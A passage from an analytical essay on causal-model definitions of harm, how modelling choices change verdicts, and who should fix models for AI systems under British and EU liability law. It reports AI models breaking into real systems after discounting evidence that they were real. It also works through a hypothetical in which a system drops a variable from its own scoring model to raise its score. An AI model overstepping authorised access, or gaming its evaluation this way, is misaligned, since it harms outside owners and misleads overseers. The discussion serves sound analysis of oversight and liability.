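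Beckers and colleagues could reply that the participants were really rating blame, since "caused the problem" can mean "was at fault for the problem". This experiment can't rule that out. But Hitchcock and Knobe found that norms of proper functioning influence causal judgements in the same way, and blame is a harder explanation to defend if what failed is a machine part.

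## Can rules for good models settle the verdict?

If norms and labels don't settle a verdict, rules that exclude bad models might, since the remaining models may all give the same verdict. The table lists what changed in each of the six cases and how the change affected the verdict under each of the two definitions.

| Case | What changes | Under BCH | Under RBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack and cannonball | The model gains variables for what killed Batman | No harm becomes strict harm | Total harm stays at 0, path-specific harm can rise to 1 |
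| Self-driving car | The car gains the option of alerting Bob | Harm becomes strict harm | 0 if the default is to do nothing, 0.5 if it is the alert |
| Repaid theft | The outcome is Bob's wealth before the repayment instead of after it | No harm becomes strict harm | Total harm rises from 0 to $K$ |
| Drowning soldier | The model gains a variable for the first sharpshooter | No harm becomes strict harm | Total harm stays at 0, path-specific harm can rise to 1 |
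| Two treatments | Different equations fit the same trial results | Treatment 1 scores anything from 0 to 0.2 | Either treatment scores anything from 0 to 0.2 |
| Pickpocket and mercy shot | The story changes and the model doesn't | Harm, but not strict harm, in both | Total harm 0 and direct harm 1 in both |

Adding variables or options can change the verdict under BCH, because BCH searches over all alternatives and contingencies for a better outcome, and a longer list gives more chances to find one. RBT involves no such search, so an extra variable or option makes no difference until the modeller uses it. The modeller still has the same freedom under RBT, through the choice of default and paths.

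Philosophers call a model apt if it is a legitimate basis for a causal verdict. We could then drop the reference to a model and say that an act harmed someone if it did so in at least one apt model. McDonald reports in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that most theories that analyse causation with causal models use this rule. The philosopher Ned Hall instead requires all apt models to agree. Under BCH, the verdict could depend on which rule we choose as well as on which models are apt. If the models with and without the first sharpshooter are both apt, the officer harmed the soldier by the "at least one" rule but not by the "all" rule.

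### When to stop adding variables

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest testing whether a model has enough variables by adding more and checking whether the verdict changes. If the verdict keeps alternating, a lawyer can fairly object to any one model in the sequence. If it stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it stopped.

Under BCH, a conservative extension never reverses a verdict that a single event harmed someone. A modeller who finds harm can therefore stop adding variables, but one who finds no harm can't be sure that the next variable won't change the verdict. The test favours the soldier's family, because the verdict changes when $S_1$ is added and doesn't change again. But it would equally favour someone who blames the cousin's sneeze unless another rule excludes the invented variable $Z$, so the test is useful only once we know which variables are allowed.

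Halpern and Hitchcock advise giving each variable enough values for the equations to work, as with the homeowner's stuck door. In another example, which they take from Jonathan Schaffer, a sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march. If the orders conflicted, the soldiers would obey the major. But if each officer's variable has only two values, one for ordering a march and one for giving no order, the model can't represent conflicting orders, so no equation can express this rule. Each variable needs a third value for some other order.

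For Bob's car, this advice excludes a model in which "not steering" covers both ignoring Bob and alerting him. It allows a model in which the only options are steering and ignoring him, because that model's equations describe both correctly.

The values of a variable can also presuppose something, such as that a person exists. Suppose Jones dies suddenly just before his 80th birthday. He wouldn't have died if he had never been born, so on a simple counterfactual theory, his birth is a cause of his death. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a variable for whether he dies then or lives on has no value if he was never born. A model with that variable therefore can't imply that his birth caused his death.

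The same reasoning applies to the wrongful life suits behind the case of Betty's broken arm. If the outcome variable measures how well a child's life goes, it has no value for a child who was never conceived, so creating the child can't count as harm. To ask whether creating the child was harmful, a modeller has to add non-existence as an outcome and give it a utility, which is much of what people disagree about in these suits.

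Their advice to use separate variables for different times applies to the repaid theft. In their example, a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire. With a single variable for fire, camping and fire depend on each other, and the equations have no consistent solution. Separate variables for May and June solve the problem. Similarly, if Eve pays Bob because she sees that he is short of money, his wealth and her payment affect each other, so the model needs his wealth at two times. But the advice doesn't settle which of the two is the outcome, and the verdict on Alice depends on that choice.

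### Variables that can vary separately

Halpern and Hitchcock also require that different variables not stand for logically related events. If one variable records whether Martha says hello and another whether she says it loudly, an intervention could make her say hello loudly without saying hello, which is meaningless.

Taken strictly, this rule excludes the five-variable model of Batman's death as Beckers and colleagues describe it, because their $S$ means that he dies of a heart attack, which he can't do and also stay alive. We can instead let $S$ mean that his heart stops and $K$ that the ball hits him while his heart is beating. But the contingency that makes the heart attack a cause has $C = 1$, $S = 0$ and $K = 0$. If $C$ means that the ball hits him, these values are contradictory, because the ball both hits him while his heart is beating and doesn't. $C$ therefore has to mean that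 someone fires the cannon. The contingency then describes a ball that misses, and the heart attack still strictly harmed Batman.

The rule has a larger effect on a much-discussed railway example. An engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on schedule. Suppose the model has one variable for each track, recording whether the train is on it. If we hold fixed that the train isn't on the right track and leave the switch alone, the train is on neither track and never arrives. Under the modified definition, throwing the switch therefore caused the arrival.

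Halpern and Hitchcock object that the train can't be on both tracks at once, so the two variables aren't independent. They recommend variables for whether each track is blocked. Neither was, and if we hold that fixed, the train arrives whatever the engineer does, so throwing the switch is no longer a cause. (Under the 2005 definition, which they use, it still can be, because that definition lets us suppose that the right track was blocked.)

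The officer's decision resembles the switch, since it determines which sharpshooter shoots. If we replace $S_1$ with a variable for whether the first rifle is jammed, the model implies that the officer did no harm, because the rifle was working and, with that held fixed, a rescue attempt ends in a fatal shot. But the independence rule doesn't require this replacement, because two sharpshooters can both shoot or both hold their fire, whereas a train can't be on two tracks. We also couldn't make the replacement a general rule, because replacing $K$ with a variable for whether the cannon misfires would make Batman's heart attack harmless.

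### What could have happened

McDonald argues that these rules are incomplete because a model is accurate only relative to a set of background possibilities, which she calls a modal profile. Suppose one switch controls two lamps, and there is only enough wire to complete one circuit at a time. If we hold the amount of wire fixed, the lamps can't both be on, so "lamp 1 is on" and "lamp 2 is on" must be two values of one variable. If we allow for more wire, they need separate variables.

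Whether the equations are true can also depend on the profile. A pigeon pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. The claim that the pigeon would peck at any red chip is true if we hold fixed what the factory makes, but false if chips could have been any colour, because a chip could then have been another shade of red.

Unusual facts about which actions are possible together can make an odd event count as a cause. The Prince of Wales promises to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:15, and biscuits are available only during those same minutes, at least 20 minutes' walk away. Because the prince could not do both, eating biscuits caused the plant to wilt. It would not have been a cause if he could have done both.

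We can't avoid the choice of profile by building a model that includes every possibility. McDonald takes one reason from Hausman, Stern and Weinberger, who describe a cylinder of gas with a plunger on top. When the plunger is locked, its position determines the volume of the gas, which affects the pressure. When the plunger is free, the weight on it determines the pressure, which affects the volume, and the volume determines the plunger's position, so no single loop-free set of equations covers both cases.

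The other reason is that almost everything would count as a cause of almost everything that happened later. A car parked near Seattle in 1932 could conceivably have travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and exploded in time to prevent the COVID-19 pandemic. If the range includes that option and good health is the default, then under the BCH definition, leaving the car parked strictly harmed everyone who caught the disease.

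Some philosophers allow only serious possibilities in a causal model. McDonald replies that seriousness would have to depend on how likely or how normal a possibility is, and that there is no single measure of either. To match people's judgements, the measure would also have to include moral and social norms, which would make causation depend partly on us.

McDonald's solution, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, is to make causation a relation between a cause, an effect and a modal profile. People choose the profile, often for practical reasons, but once they have chosen it, she writes, "it is in no sense up to us what causes what".

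McDonald's view describes the dispute about Bob's car well. The car harmed Bob, but not strictly, relative to what its software could do, and it strictly harmed him relative to what a car with a working alert could do, if he is right about his driving. The view can also explain why people judge the pickpocket and the mercy shot differently, if they treat the torture as certain and Eve's theft as something that might not have happened. It doesn't help with the two treatments, where everyone accepts the alternatives and the question is what would have followed from them.

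The view clears the officer if we hold fixed that nothing could have stopped the first sharpshooter from shooting at a rescuer. The sharpshooter's shot is then no more distinct from the rescue attempt than one lamp is from the other. But if we hold fixed that Tom's timer was bound to work, the same reasoning clears Mara. McDonald suggests that one reason people prefer some profiles is that they support predictions in many everyday situations. That is a reason to think about causes in a certain way, but a court would need a different kind of reason to choose between the officer and the soldier's family.

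### Verdicts that ignore inessential variables

In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow (2018) looks for what he calls a model-invariant theory of causation, one that gives the same verdict in every correct model. Its verdicts don't change when an inessential variable is removed, such as one for whether the filament is hot in a model of a switch and a light bulb.

In Gallow's definition of "inessential", a variable's parents are the variables that appear in its equation, and its children are the variables whose equations it appears in. Roughly, an intermediate variable is inessential if it has one parent and at most one child, the parent doesn't also affect the child directly, and every remaining variable can still take all its values after the intermediate one is removed.

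By this test, $K$ is essential to the model of Batman's death because it has two parents, the cannonball and the stopped heart. Gallow rejects a model with the same form as $D = H \lor C$ because it wrongly represents the two causes as acting along separate routes. If he is right, leaving out $K$ is a mistake.

Gallow's rules also exclude the simplest model of the drowning soldier, in which the soldier dies whatever anyone does, because an equation is correct only if its variable can take each of its values. In the repaired model, which has variables for death by bullet and death by water, $S_1$ is inessential because its only parent is the officer's decision, its only child is death by bullet, and the decision affects that death only through the two sharpshooters. Removing $S_1$ changes BCH's verdict on the officer, so BCH is not model-invariant. Gallow wants his own theory to count preempting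 causes as causes, but not switches. If the officer's decision is a switch, a theory that met both aims would count the heart attack as a cause but not the decision.

But Gallow's models, unlike BCH's, label each value as either default or deviant. He needs the labels because two cases can have matching equations but differ in what caused what. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and jumps clear. The boulder's fall didn't cause the hiker to survive. With suitable coding, the same equations describe a politician whose vote passes a bill that a colleague would otherwise have passed, and that vote did cause the bill to pass.

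Gallow grants that a theory with such labels is incomplete until someone explains how to assign them. He also suggests that your death may be the default if we take it for granted that your food is poisoned. By the same reasoning, the soldier's death might be the default once he is in the river. So a modeller who can no longer change the verdict by adding $S_1$ may still be able to change it by relabelling the death. Gallow's rules also don't determine whether Bob's car could have alerted him, when to measure Bob's wealth, or which equations describe the patients.

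His theory also has competitors. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther call a 2021 version of it the strongest rival to their own analysis, but they think theirs fits people's causal judgements better.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the philosopher James Woodward's intervention-based account of causation lacks effective constraints on variables. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for choosing them. One is independent fixability, which requires that each variable can be set to any of its values without forcing another variable to take a particular value, except by causing it to.

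This criterion counts against Beckers and colleagues' model of the parent who chooses between two children. Fixing whether each child lives also fixes the combined outcome by definition. If the model leaves out the separate variables for each child, its verdict is that the choice did not harm the parent.

Woodward is also among those who require interventions on a cause to be well defined, according to *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. Total cholesterol and "not steering" for Bob's car fail this requirement because it is ambiguous what changing the total or not steering involves. The invented variable $Z$ fails because it stands for nothing that anyone could change. The first sharpshooter's shot and Bob's wealth at either time pass both tests, so Woodward's criteria don't settle those two disputes.

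### What a simplified model has to keep

Beckers and colleagues suggest simplifying large models because checking for harm can be slow. The check is at least as hard as checking for actual causation, which is DP-complete. A DP problem combines a search that must succeed with one that must fail. For causation, the first looks for a contingency under which the event makes the difference (AC2), and the second looks for a smaller part of the event that also does so (AC3). For a single event, only the first search is needed, but with 40 other variables there are about a trillion sets to try.

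In the case of the drone that bombed the refugee camp, a policymaker who wants a smaller model might well remove the variable for whether the rebels' attack kills the refugees, since the attack never killed them. The smaller model still correctly predicts whether the refugees die under every combination of bombing and planned attack, but the verdict on the bombing changes from strict harm to no harm.

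To keep the verdict, the simplified model has to preserve more than these predictions. For each alternative $x'$ to what the agent did, let

$$b(x') = \max_{W}\; u\big(O_{X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w}\big)$$

where $w$ gives the variables in $W$ their actual values. This is the best utility that we can reach by switching to $x'$ and holding some set of facts fixed. If the actual outcome is below the default, a single event harms exactly when $b(x')$ is above the actual utility for some $x'$. A simplification is therefore safe if it leaves $b(x')$ unchanged for every alternative and also preserves the outcome that would follow $x'$ with nothing held fixed, which H3 needs. Removing a variable leaves fewer sets to hold fixed, so a policymaker who simplifies in this way may miss a harm but won't invent one.

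Calculating $b(x')$ in the full model would defeat the purpose of simplifying, but we can remove some variables without a search. If a variable has one parent and is that parent's only child, we can achieve anything by holding the parent fixed that we could by holding the variable fixed. (If the parent is the event itself, holding the variable fixed just cancels the change.) In the model of Batman's death, we can remove $S$ for this reason, which leaves $K = \lnot H \land C$ and $D = H \lor K$. The heart attack still strictly harms him. We can't remove $K$. Gallow's test for inessential variables is too permissive for this purpose, because it would let a policymaker remove the first sharpshooter.

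### Missing facts and choices of description

If everyone knew everything that happened in the six cases, and everything that would have happened under any intervention, some of the disagreements would disappear, because they come from ignorance of the facts. The rest come from how people choose to describe the situation.

| Case | What the facts would settle | What people would still have to choose |
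|---|---|---|
| Heart attack and cannonball | Which came first | Whether to represent what killed Batman |
| Self-driving car | Whether Bob would have passed the obstacle | Whether alerting him was an option |
| Repaid theft | How much Eve paid and when | When to measure Bob's wealth |
| Drowning soldier | Whether he would have lived if the first rifle had jammed | Whether a jammed rifle is relevant |
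| Two treatments | Which patients each treatment would save or kill | Which treatment to compare with |
| Pickpocket and mercy shot | What Eve would have done | Whether to count Alice's effect on Eve |

In the treatment case, the problem is mostly missing facts, since a trial gives only bounds on the harm. But if recovery is partly a matter of chance, there may be no fact about how a patient would have done on the other treatment, and then writing the equations also involves a choice.

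People disagree about whether the choices that remain reveal a defect in the definitions. Gallow argues that we shouldn't have to worry that the answer to whether one event caused another will change as we consider more variables. Noticing the first sharpshooter doesn't change what the officer did to the soldier. This is a good argument against BCH in that case, but it requires a theory that nobody has fully supplied, since Gallow's own depends on labels that someone has to assign.

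A bolder view is that there is a fact about who harmed whom, regardless of the model. The heart attack case supports this view, because people add $K$ to get a verdict they already believe, so they seem to be fitting the model to something independent of it. An account of which models are correct might then recover the fact in harder cases. But Gallow, in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, says it is still unclear what makes a structural equations model correct, and disputes the usual answer, that certain counterfactuals have to be true. The case of the parent with two children also offers no shared judgement for a model to fit, since Beckers and colleagues find strict harm where there is none on the counterfactual comparative account.

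Beckers and colleagues regard the dependence on a model as useful because it makes disagreements explicit. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a serious traffic accident. An engineer blames the road's design, an educator poor driver training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each can be right, given a suitable choice of variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) also defends this dependence for causation in general, starting from the idea that causal concepts are for reasoning about how to manipulate things.

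Comparing the models works well for Bob and the manufacturer, whose models differ because they disagree about what the car could have done. It works less well in the officer's case. His lawyer and the soldier's family might agree about the river, both rifles and what would have happened if either rifle had jammed, yet reach opposite verdicts because only one of their models includes the first sharpshooter. Comparing the models would show them this difference without identifying what they disagree about.

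It may be better to treat "did the officer harm the soldier?" as an incomplete question, like asking whether a treatment works without saying compared with what. Richens and colleagues defend their default actions this way, and McDonald's view of causation is similar. Once someone specifies the comparison, the answer no longer depends on taste. But a court would still have to choose the comparison, just as it would have to choose between the pickpocket's total and direct harm.

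Even so, stating the alternative and the contingency along with the verdict narrows the dispute. Someone using BCH could report that the officer harmed the soldier, and that the soldier would have lived if the officer had attempted a rescue and the first sharpshooter had not shot. Adding variables in a conservative extension can't make this second claim false. The lawyer and the family could both accept it and argue about whether it is a reason to say that the officer harmed him.

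## Who should fix the model an AI system reasons with?

The officer's lawyer and the soldier's family can argue for months about which model to use. A self-driving car has only seconds to act, so someone has to choose its model before it sets off. If the car then injures a person, someone also has to choose a model for deciding whether it did harm. The best person to make one of these choices may be a poor choice for the other.

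### Acting and judging

A system choosing an action doesn't know what will happen, so its model needs probabilities. The model also has to be small enough to use in the time available. People who judge the action afterwards know much more about what happened, and they may need variables that would have been useless to the system. For example, whether the manufacturer installed an emergency alert matters a great deal to Bob's complaint about the car that steered him into a fence, but the car could do nothing about that in the 8 seconds it had.

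If we judged a system with the model it acted on, we would miss that model's mistakes. A drone whose model has no variable for refugees predicts that bombing a refugee camp will harm no refugees, and if we use the same model to judge the bombing afterwards, we will find no harm. A court still needs to see the model as evidence of what the designers had prepared for, but the court doesn't have to adopt it.

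Some security tests of AI systems illustrate the difference. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the models could reach the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed this internet access in the first three cases to a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

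Suppose a system represents this situation with a variable $R$, which is 1 if the target is real. A break-in is worth $g$ to the testers and costs a real owner $L$. If the system gives $R = 1$ a probability of $r$ and subtracts $\lambda$ times the expected harm to the owner, it breaks in only if

$$g > (1 + \lambda)\, r L$$

With $g = 1$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 9$, a one in 10,000 chance that the target is real is enough to stop it. But if the causal model fixes $R$ at 0, the right-hand side is zero, so no value of $\lambda$ would stop it. This is only an illustration, since language models don't normally calculate harm this way. Anyone judging the break-in afterwards would set $R$ to 1, because the systems were real. What the testers told the language models helps explain why they acted, but it doesn't change what happened to the owners.

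The mistake was also hard to find. Anthropic ran an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic already had, and these contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic noticed the gap only because it was collecting material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

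### Five candidates

Each person or institution that might fix the model knows something the others don't, and most have a reason to prefer one model over another.

| Who | What they know | What they gain from a favourable model | How their errors might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The sensors, the software and the test results | Fewer findings of harm against its products | Accidents, outside tests, disclosure in court |
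| A regulator or legislature | Results from many manufacturers | A growing industry and fewer visible failures | Yearly safety figures, public consultation |
| A court | The evidence about one event from both sides | Little, apart from a quicker case | The opposing lawyer, an appeal |
| The people affected | What they lost and what they would probably have done | Compensation | Contrary evidence from records or simulators |
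| The AI system | Its own inputs at the time | A higher score, if it calculates its own penalty for harm | Comparison with a model that someone else built |

The developer is well suited to write the model the system uses to act, because it knows best what the system can detect or do. But it is a poor choice to write the model used to judge whether the system caused harm. Extra variables and options favour the accuser under BCH, so the developer benefits from a model with few of them. Even an honest developer may produce such a model, because engineers leave things out to make a system fast.

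Regulators have interests too. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on new rules from Britain's Department for Transport, puts the potential value of the self-driving industry at up to £42 billion by 2035, with 38,000 jobs. A government that hopes for those jobs has some reason to prefer a lenient baseline, although it would also take much of the blame for a series of accidents.

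### Britain's rules on handing back control

Beckers and colleagues devised the fence case with Britain's legal debate in mind. They note that the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland, wanted manufacturers, not drivers, to be responsible for a self-driving car's crashes. Parliament then passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which bases responsibility partly on time.

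While an approved self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives. If that person has to take over, the car issues a transition demand, which starts a transition period. The immunity ends with that period, even if the person hasn't taken control, except for offences that result from the car's failure to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond.

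Under section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister must set requirements for this handover, as far as is reasonably practicable. The person must have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and cope if nobody takes over.

These requirements suggest a different model of Bob's crash. We previously treated alerting Bob and steering into the fence as two values of one variable, so the car could do only one of them. But a car that has to keep driving safely after it issues a demand can alert Bob at once and still steer into the fence at the last moment if he hasn't taken over.

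Suppose a fraction $q$ of drivers would take control and get past the obstacle, a fraction $s$ would take control and crash into it, and the rest wouldn't take control in time. With the same utilities as before, the expected utility of this combined option is

$$q + 0.5(1 - q - s) = 0.5 + 0.5(q - s)$$

Steering into the fence without an alert is worth 0.5, so the combined option is better whenever $q$ is larger than $s$. If 30% of drivers would succeed and 10% would crash, the combined option is worth 0.6, compared with 0.3 for an alert with no fallback. This assumes that the car can still reach the fence safely after waiting, which engineers would have to test. The Act doesn't explicitly require an alert in every emergency.

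The Act doesn't fix the length of the transition period. The Department for Transport says that an existing United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of 10 seconds, after which an unattended car must bring itself to a safe stop. A draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum and leaves the manufacturer to justify the period in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer would then choose a number that might later help decide whether its car or the driver was at fault.

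The department asked whether Britain should set its own minimum, and whether the rules should vary with the situation or the person. In modelling terms, it was asking whether a driver's reaction time should be a constant or depend on other variables. One obvious variable is what the driver was doing. A user-in-charge must stay awake and in the driving seat but doesn't have to watch the road. They can use a built-in screen that switches off when the car issues a handover demand, so Bob might have been watching a film.

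Parts of the Act rely on causal verdicts without defining causation. After a handover, the driver remains immune if an offence results from something the car did earlier, unless it also results from the driver's own careless conduct. Suppose a car hands back control too close to a queue of traffic, and the driver then brakes late. A court has to decide whether the collision resulted from the handover, the late braking or both, and it may need a model with a separate variable for each. Another provision prevents courts from treating everything the car does as the driver's doing.

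The Act is more specific about who loses when the evidence doesn't establish which equation is true. A driver who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. If the driver instead blames the car for handling a missed handover badly, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt.

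Parliament didn't bring these sections into force when it passed the Act, and the government is still working out the detailed rules.

### A careful and competent driver

Ministers must also publish safety principles, which are the nearest thing in the British rules to a default action. The draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that self-driving cars be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions had considered two other standards: as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average human driver.

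Different default drivers can give different verdicts on the same crash. Suppose a child runs into the road outside a school. An average driver would have hit the child, and a careful one would already have slowed down. If a self-driving car hits the child, the RBT harm is zero when the default is the average driver and large when it is the careful driver. If the default is a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, we first need to decide whose fault the accident would have been.

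The draft describes careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, rather than crash rates. That makes it more useful for judging a single crash, because we can ask what a driver who behaved that way would have done. A lower crash rate doesn't show this, because a fleet could halve the number of deaths and still kill some people who would have survived with a careful driver.

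But the principles are mainly for deciding which cars to allow on the road. The draft leaves handovers to other rules, and it mentions only that a regulator might use the principles when deciding whether to investigate or punish. Nobody has proposed that a court use them as the baseline for harm, though a lawyer could reasonably suggest it.

The public has had some say in this baseline. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The transport department later commissioned six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard but often found the phrase ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. This seems a good way to involve the people affected, who have no special knowledge of the software but can say what they expect of vehicles that share the road with them.

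### What Europe's courts can presume

The European Union has left more of the model to the courts. Its product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software as well as physical goods. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Like the BCH default utility, this test depends on what someone can reasonably expect, but it applies to the product rather than to how well off the person is.

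Three provisions help claimants who can't see inside the product:

- **Disclosure.** A claimant whose case is plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer doesn't hand it over, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Typical damage.** If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
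- **Excessive difficulty.** If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also obtain evidence from the claimant if it shows a need for that evidence. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, claimants don't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics before a court can find the difficulties excessive.

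Suppose Bob bought his car in a country that applies these rules, and a court decides that leaving out the emergency alert was a defect. If his injuries are typical of that defect, the court presumes that the missing alert caused them. In effect, the court starts with the equation in which Bob gets past the obstacle, and the manufacturer has to produce evidence for the one in which he doesn't. A simulator study in which only 30% of drivers get past it might be enough to rebut the presumption. The presumption therefore matters most when neither side has good evidence about Bob's driving.

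It doesn't settle whether the alert belongs in the model, because that question comes up earlier, when the court decides whether the car was defective. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one is already on sale or appears later, so Bob can't win just by pointing to a rival car with a better alert. He could still argue that people are entitled to expect such an alert.

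Neither the British Act nor the directive mentions causal models, but both settle some of the choices a modeller would otherwise have to make:

| Modelling choice | British rules | European directive |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Whether someone commits a driving offence | Death, injury, and damage to certain property or data |
| The options | The car has to cope if nobody takes over | A better product isn't enough to show a defect |
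| Uncertain equations | The driver must prove most of what immunity requires | Courts presume some causal links unless the manufacturer rebuts them |
| The baseline | A careful and competent driver, in the draft principles | The safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires |
| Two causes together | Careless driving after a handover can end the driver's immunity | A third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability |

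The last row applies only once a court has found that both things were causes. Causation isn't among the 18 terms the directive defines, and the articles on proof have no rule for a backup cause that never took effect, such as Tom's greenhouse timer. A manufacturer could argue that the damage would have happened anyway, and the national court would have to decide whether that matters.

The directive covers products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 27 member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. As of late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three states that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed the new law in November, but the proposed starting date is 1 January 2027,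 after the deadline (*Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

National versions may also differ in ways that affect verdicts. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts describe the "excessive difficulties" test in less demanding terms. If those drafts become law, a Swedish court might presume a causal link that a German court would require the claimant to prove on the same evidence. The directive is supposed to prevent such differences, so judges may have to decide whether it allows the wording.

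### Models that people write, and models that machines write

People could write or check the model before the system acts, instead of arguing about it after an accident. Guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out in 2024, takes this approach. It uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

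This would make the acting model available for inspection, a large advantage over a model inside a neural network. But the proof holds only relative to the world model. If the model for Bob's car has no emergency alert, a verifier could correctly prove that the car always takes the least harmful of its options, and someone would still have to notice that the alert is missing. People can do that when the model has five equations, but with five million they would have to rely on tests and other software, so the model would be open to inspection mainly in principle.

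An AI system could also write the model itself. A language model can turn an accident report into variables and equations much faster than a committee can, but its choice of variables may depend on how someone worded the report. "The car steered into the fence" suggests a variable for whether the car steered, and adding "without warning the driver" suggests another for whether it gave a warning. Both descriptions are true of Bob's crash, but the second makes strict harm much easier to find.

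A developer could test whether a report's wording affects the verdict by rewriting the report many times without changing the facts, asking the system for a causal model each time, and calculating the verdict from each model. If the verdict changes, whoever writes the reports has some control over it. Stable verdicts would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the system might leave out the same important variable every time.

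Letting a system write the model used to score it is riskier. Suppose an AI system, rather than Mara, controls Tom's heater, and training subtracts $\lambda$ times the path-specific harm from the system's score. If the model includes the timer, switching the heater off counts as a harm of 1. Without the timer, the model predicts that the seedlings die either way, so the harm is 0. If training can change the model as well as the system's behaviour, dropping the timer raises the score for switching the heater off by $\lambda$ without helping the seedlings.

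Someone other than the system has to require that the model include the timer. Training the model separately and rewarding it only for accurate predictions would prevent many convenient errors, but it wouldn't prevent the omission of the timer, because the model predicts what happens to the seedlings just as well without it.

### Dividing the work

The five candidates' strengths suit different parts of a model. It makes sense to give the equations to whoever can best find out the facts, and the other choices to someone with the authority to make them.

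Britain plans to have independent inspectors investigate incidents involving self-driving cars, as existing bodies do for air, rail and sea accidents. The inspectors will look for causes without assigning blame. They would be well suited to writing the equations in a model of Bob's crash, since they could examine the car's records and run the simulator study without a stake in the result. They would be less suited to deciding what Bob was entitled to expect, which is a question for legislators or a court.

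The people affected should have the most influence over the utilities. Bob knows better than the manufacturer how bad his injury is for him, although he has a reason to exaggerate. The system's records are valuable evidence of what it detected and predicted, but its assessment of whether it did harm shouldn't count for more than a defendant's would.

A court then has to choose between the remaining models. Halpern and Hitchcock observe that a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes must be able to justify the model, and the other side needs to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. In Bob's case, the manufacturer could use evidence to challenge the equation for his driving, and could challenge the model's emergency alert by arguing that nobody could reasonably expect one. With rules for apt models, both sides would know which other attacks are fair, but the rules wouldn't determine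 which side wins.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Fixing the model before anything happens can stop people from tailoring it to the verdict they want. But accidents often involve things nobody thought to include, and a manufacturer could design its cars around the model's gaps.

A completely fixed model would also be hard to reconcile with European law. Courts have to consider all the circumstances when they decide whether a product is defective, and a contract can't limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A purchase agreement that made Bob accept the manufacturer's model probably wouldn't bind him if it reduced what he could claim. It is more practical to fix the baseline and the rules for adding variables in advance, and let new evidence change the equations.

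Publishing the model lets outsiders find missing variables before someone gets hurt. But it may reveal trade secrets and could help people exploit the system. For example, a driver who knows that a car always brakes for anyone who cuts in can cut in whenever they like. As a compromise, the European directive has manufacturers disclose evidence only to claimants with a plausible case, and lets courts protect any secrets in that evidence. This is less risky for the manufacturer, but outsiders first see the model only after someone has been hurt.

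Disclosure also helps little if nobody can understand the evidence. Courts will be able to order a manufacturer to present its evidence in an easily understood form, if the effort is proportionate. Reed Smith warns companies that they may have to compile or classify evidence instead of handing over existing documents. A manufacturer could comply by supplying a short causal model of the accident, but it would then be writing the first draft of the model that the court uses.

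A third safeguard is to calculate the verdict in every admissible model and report all the results. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest expressing uncertainty by assigning probabilities to causal models. This works when the models differ on facts. If investigators are 70% sure that Bob would have got past the obstacle, they can report a 70% chance that the car strictly harmed him, assuming that the alert was an option. But it makes little sense to say there is a 70% chance that the alert *counts* as an option. The investigators would do better to report that the chance of strict harm is 70% if the alert counts and zero if it doesn't.

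Counting models would be no better. Nine of ten admissible models might yield a verdict of no harm only because someone submitted nine versions of the same model.

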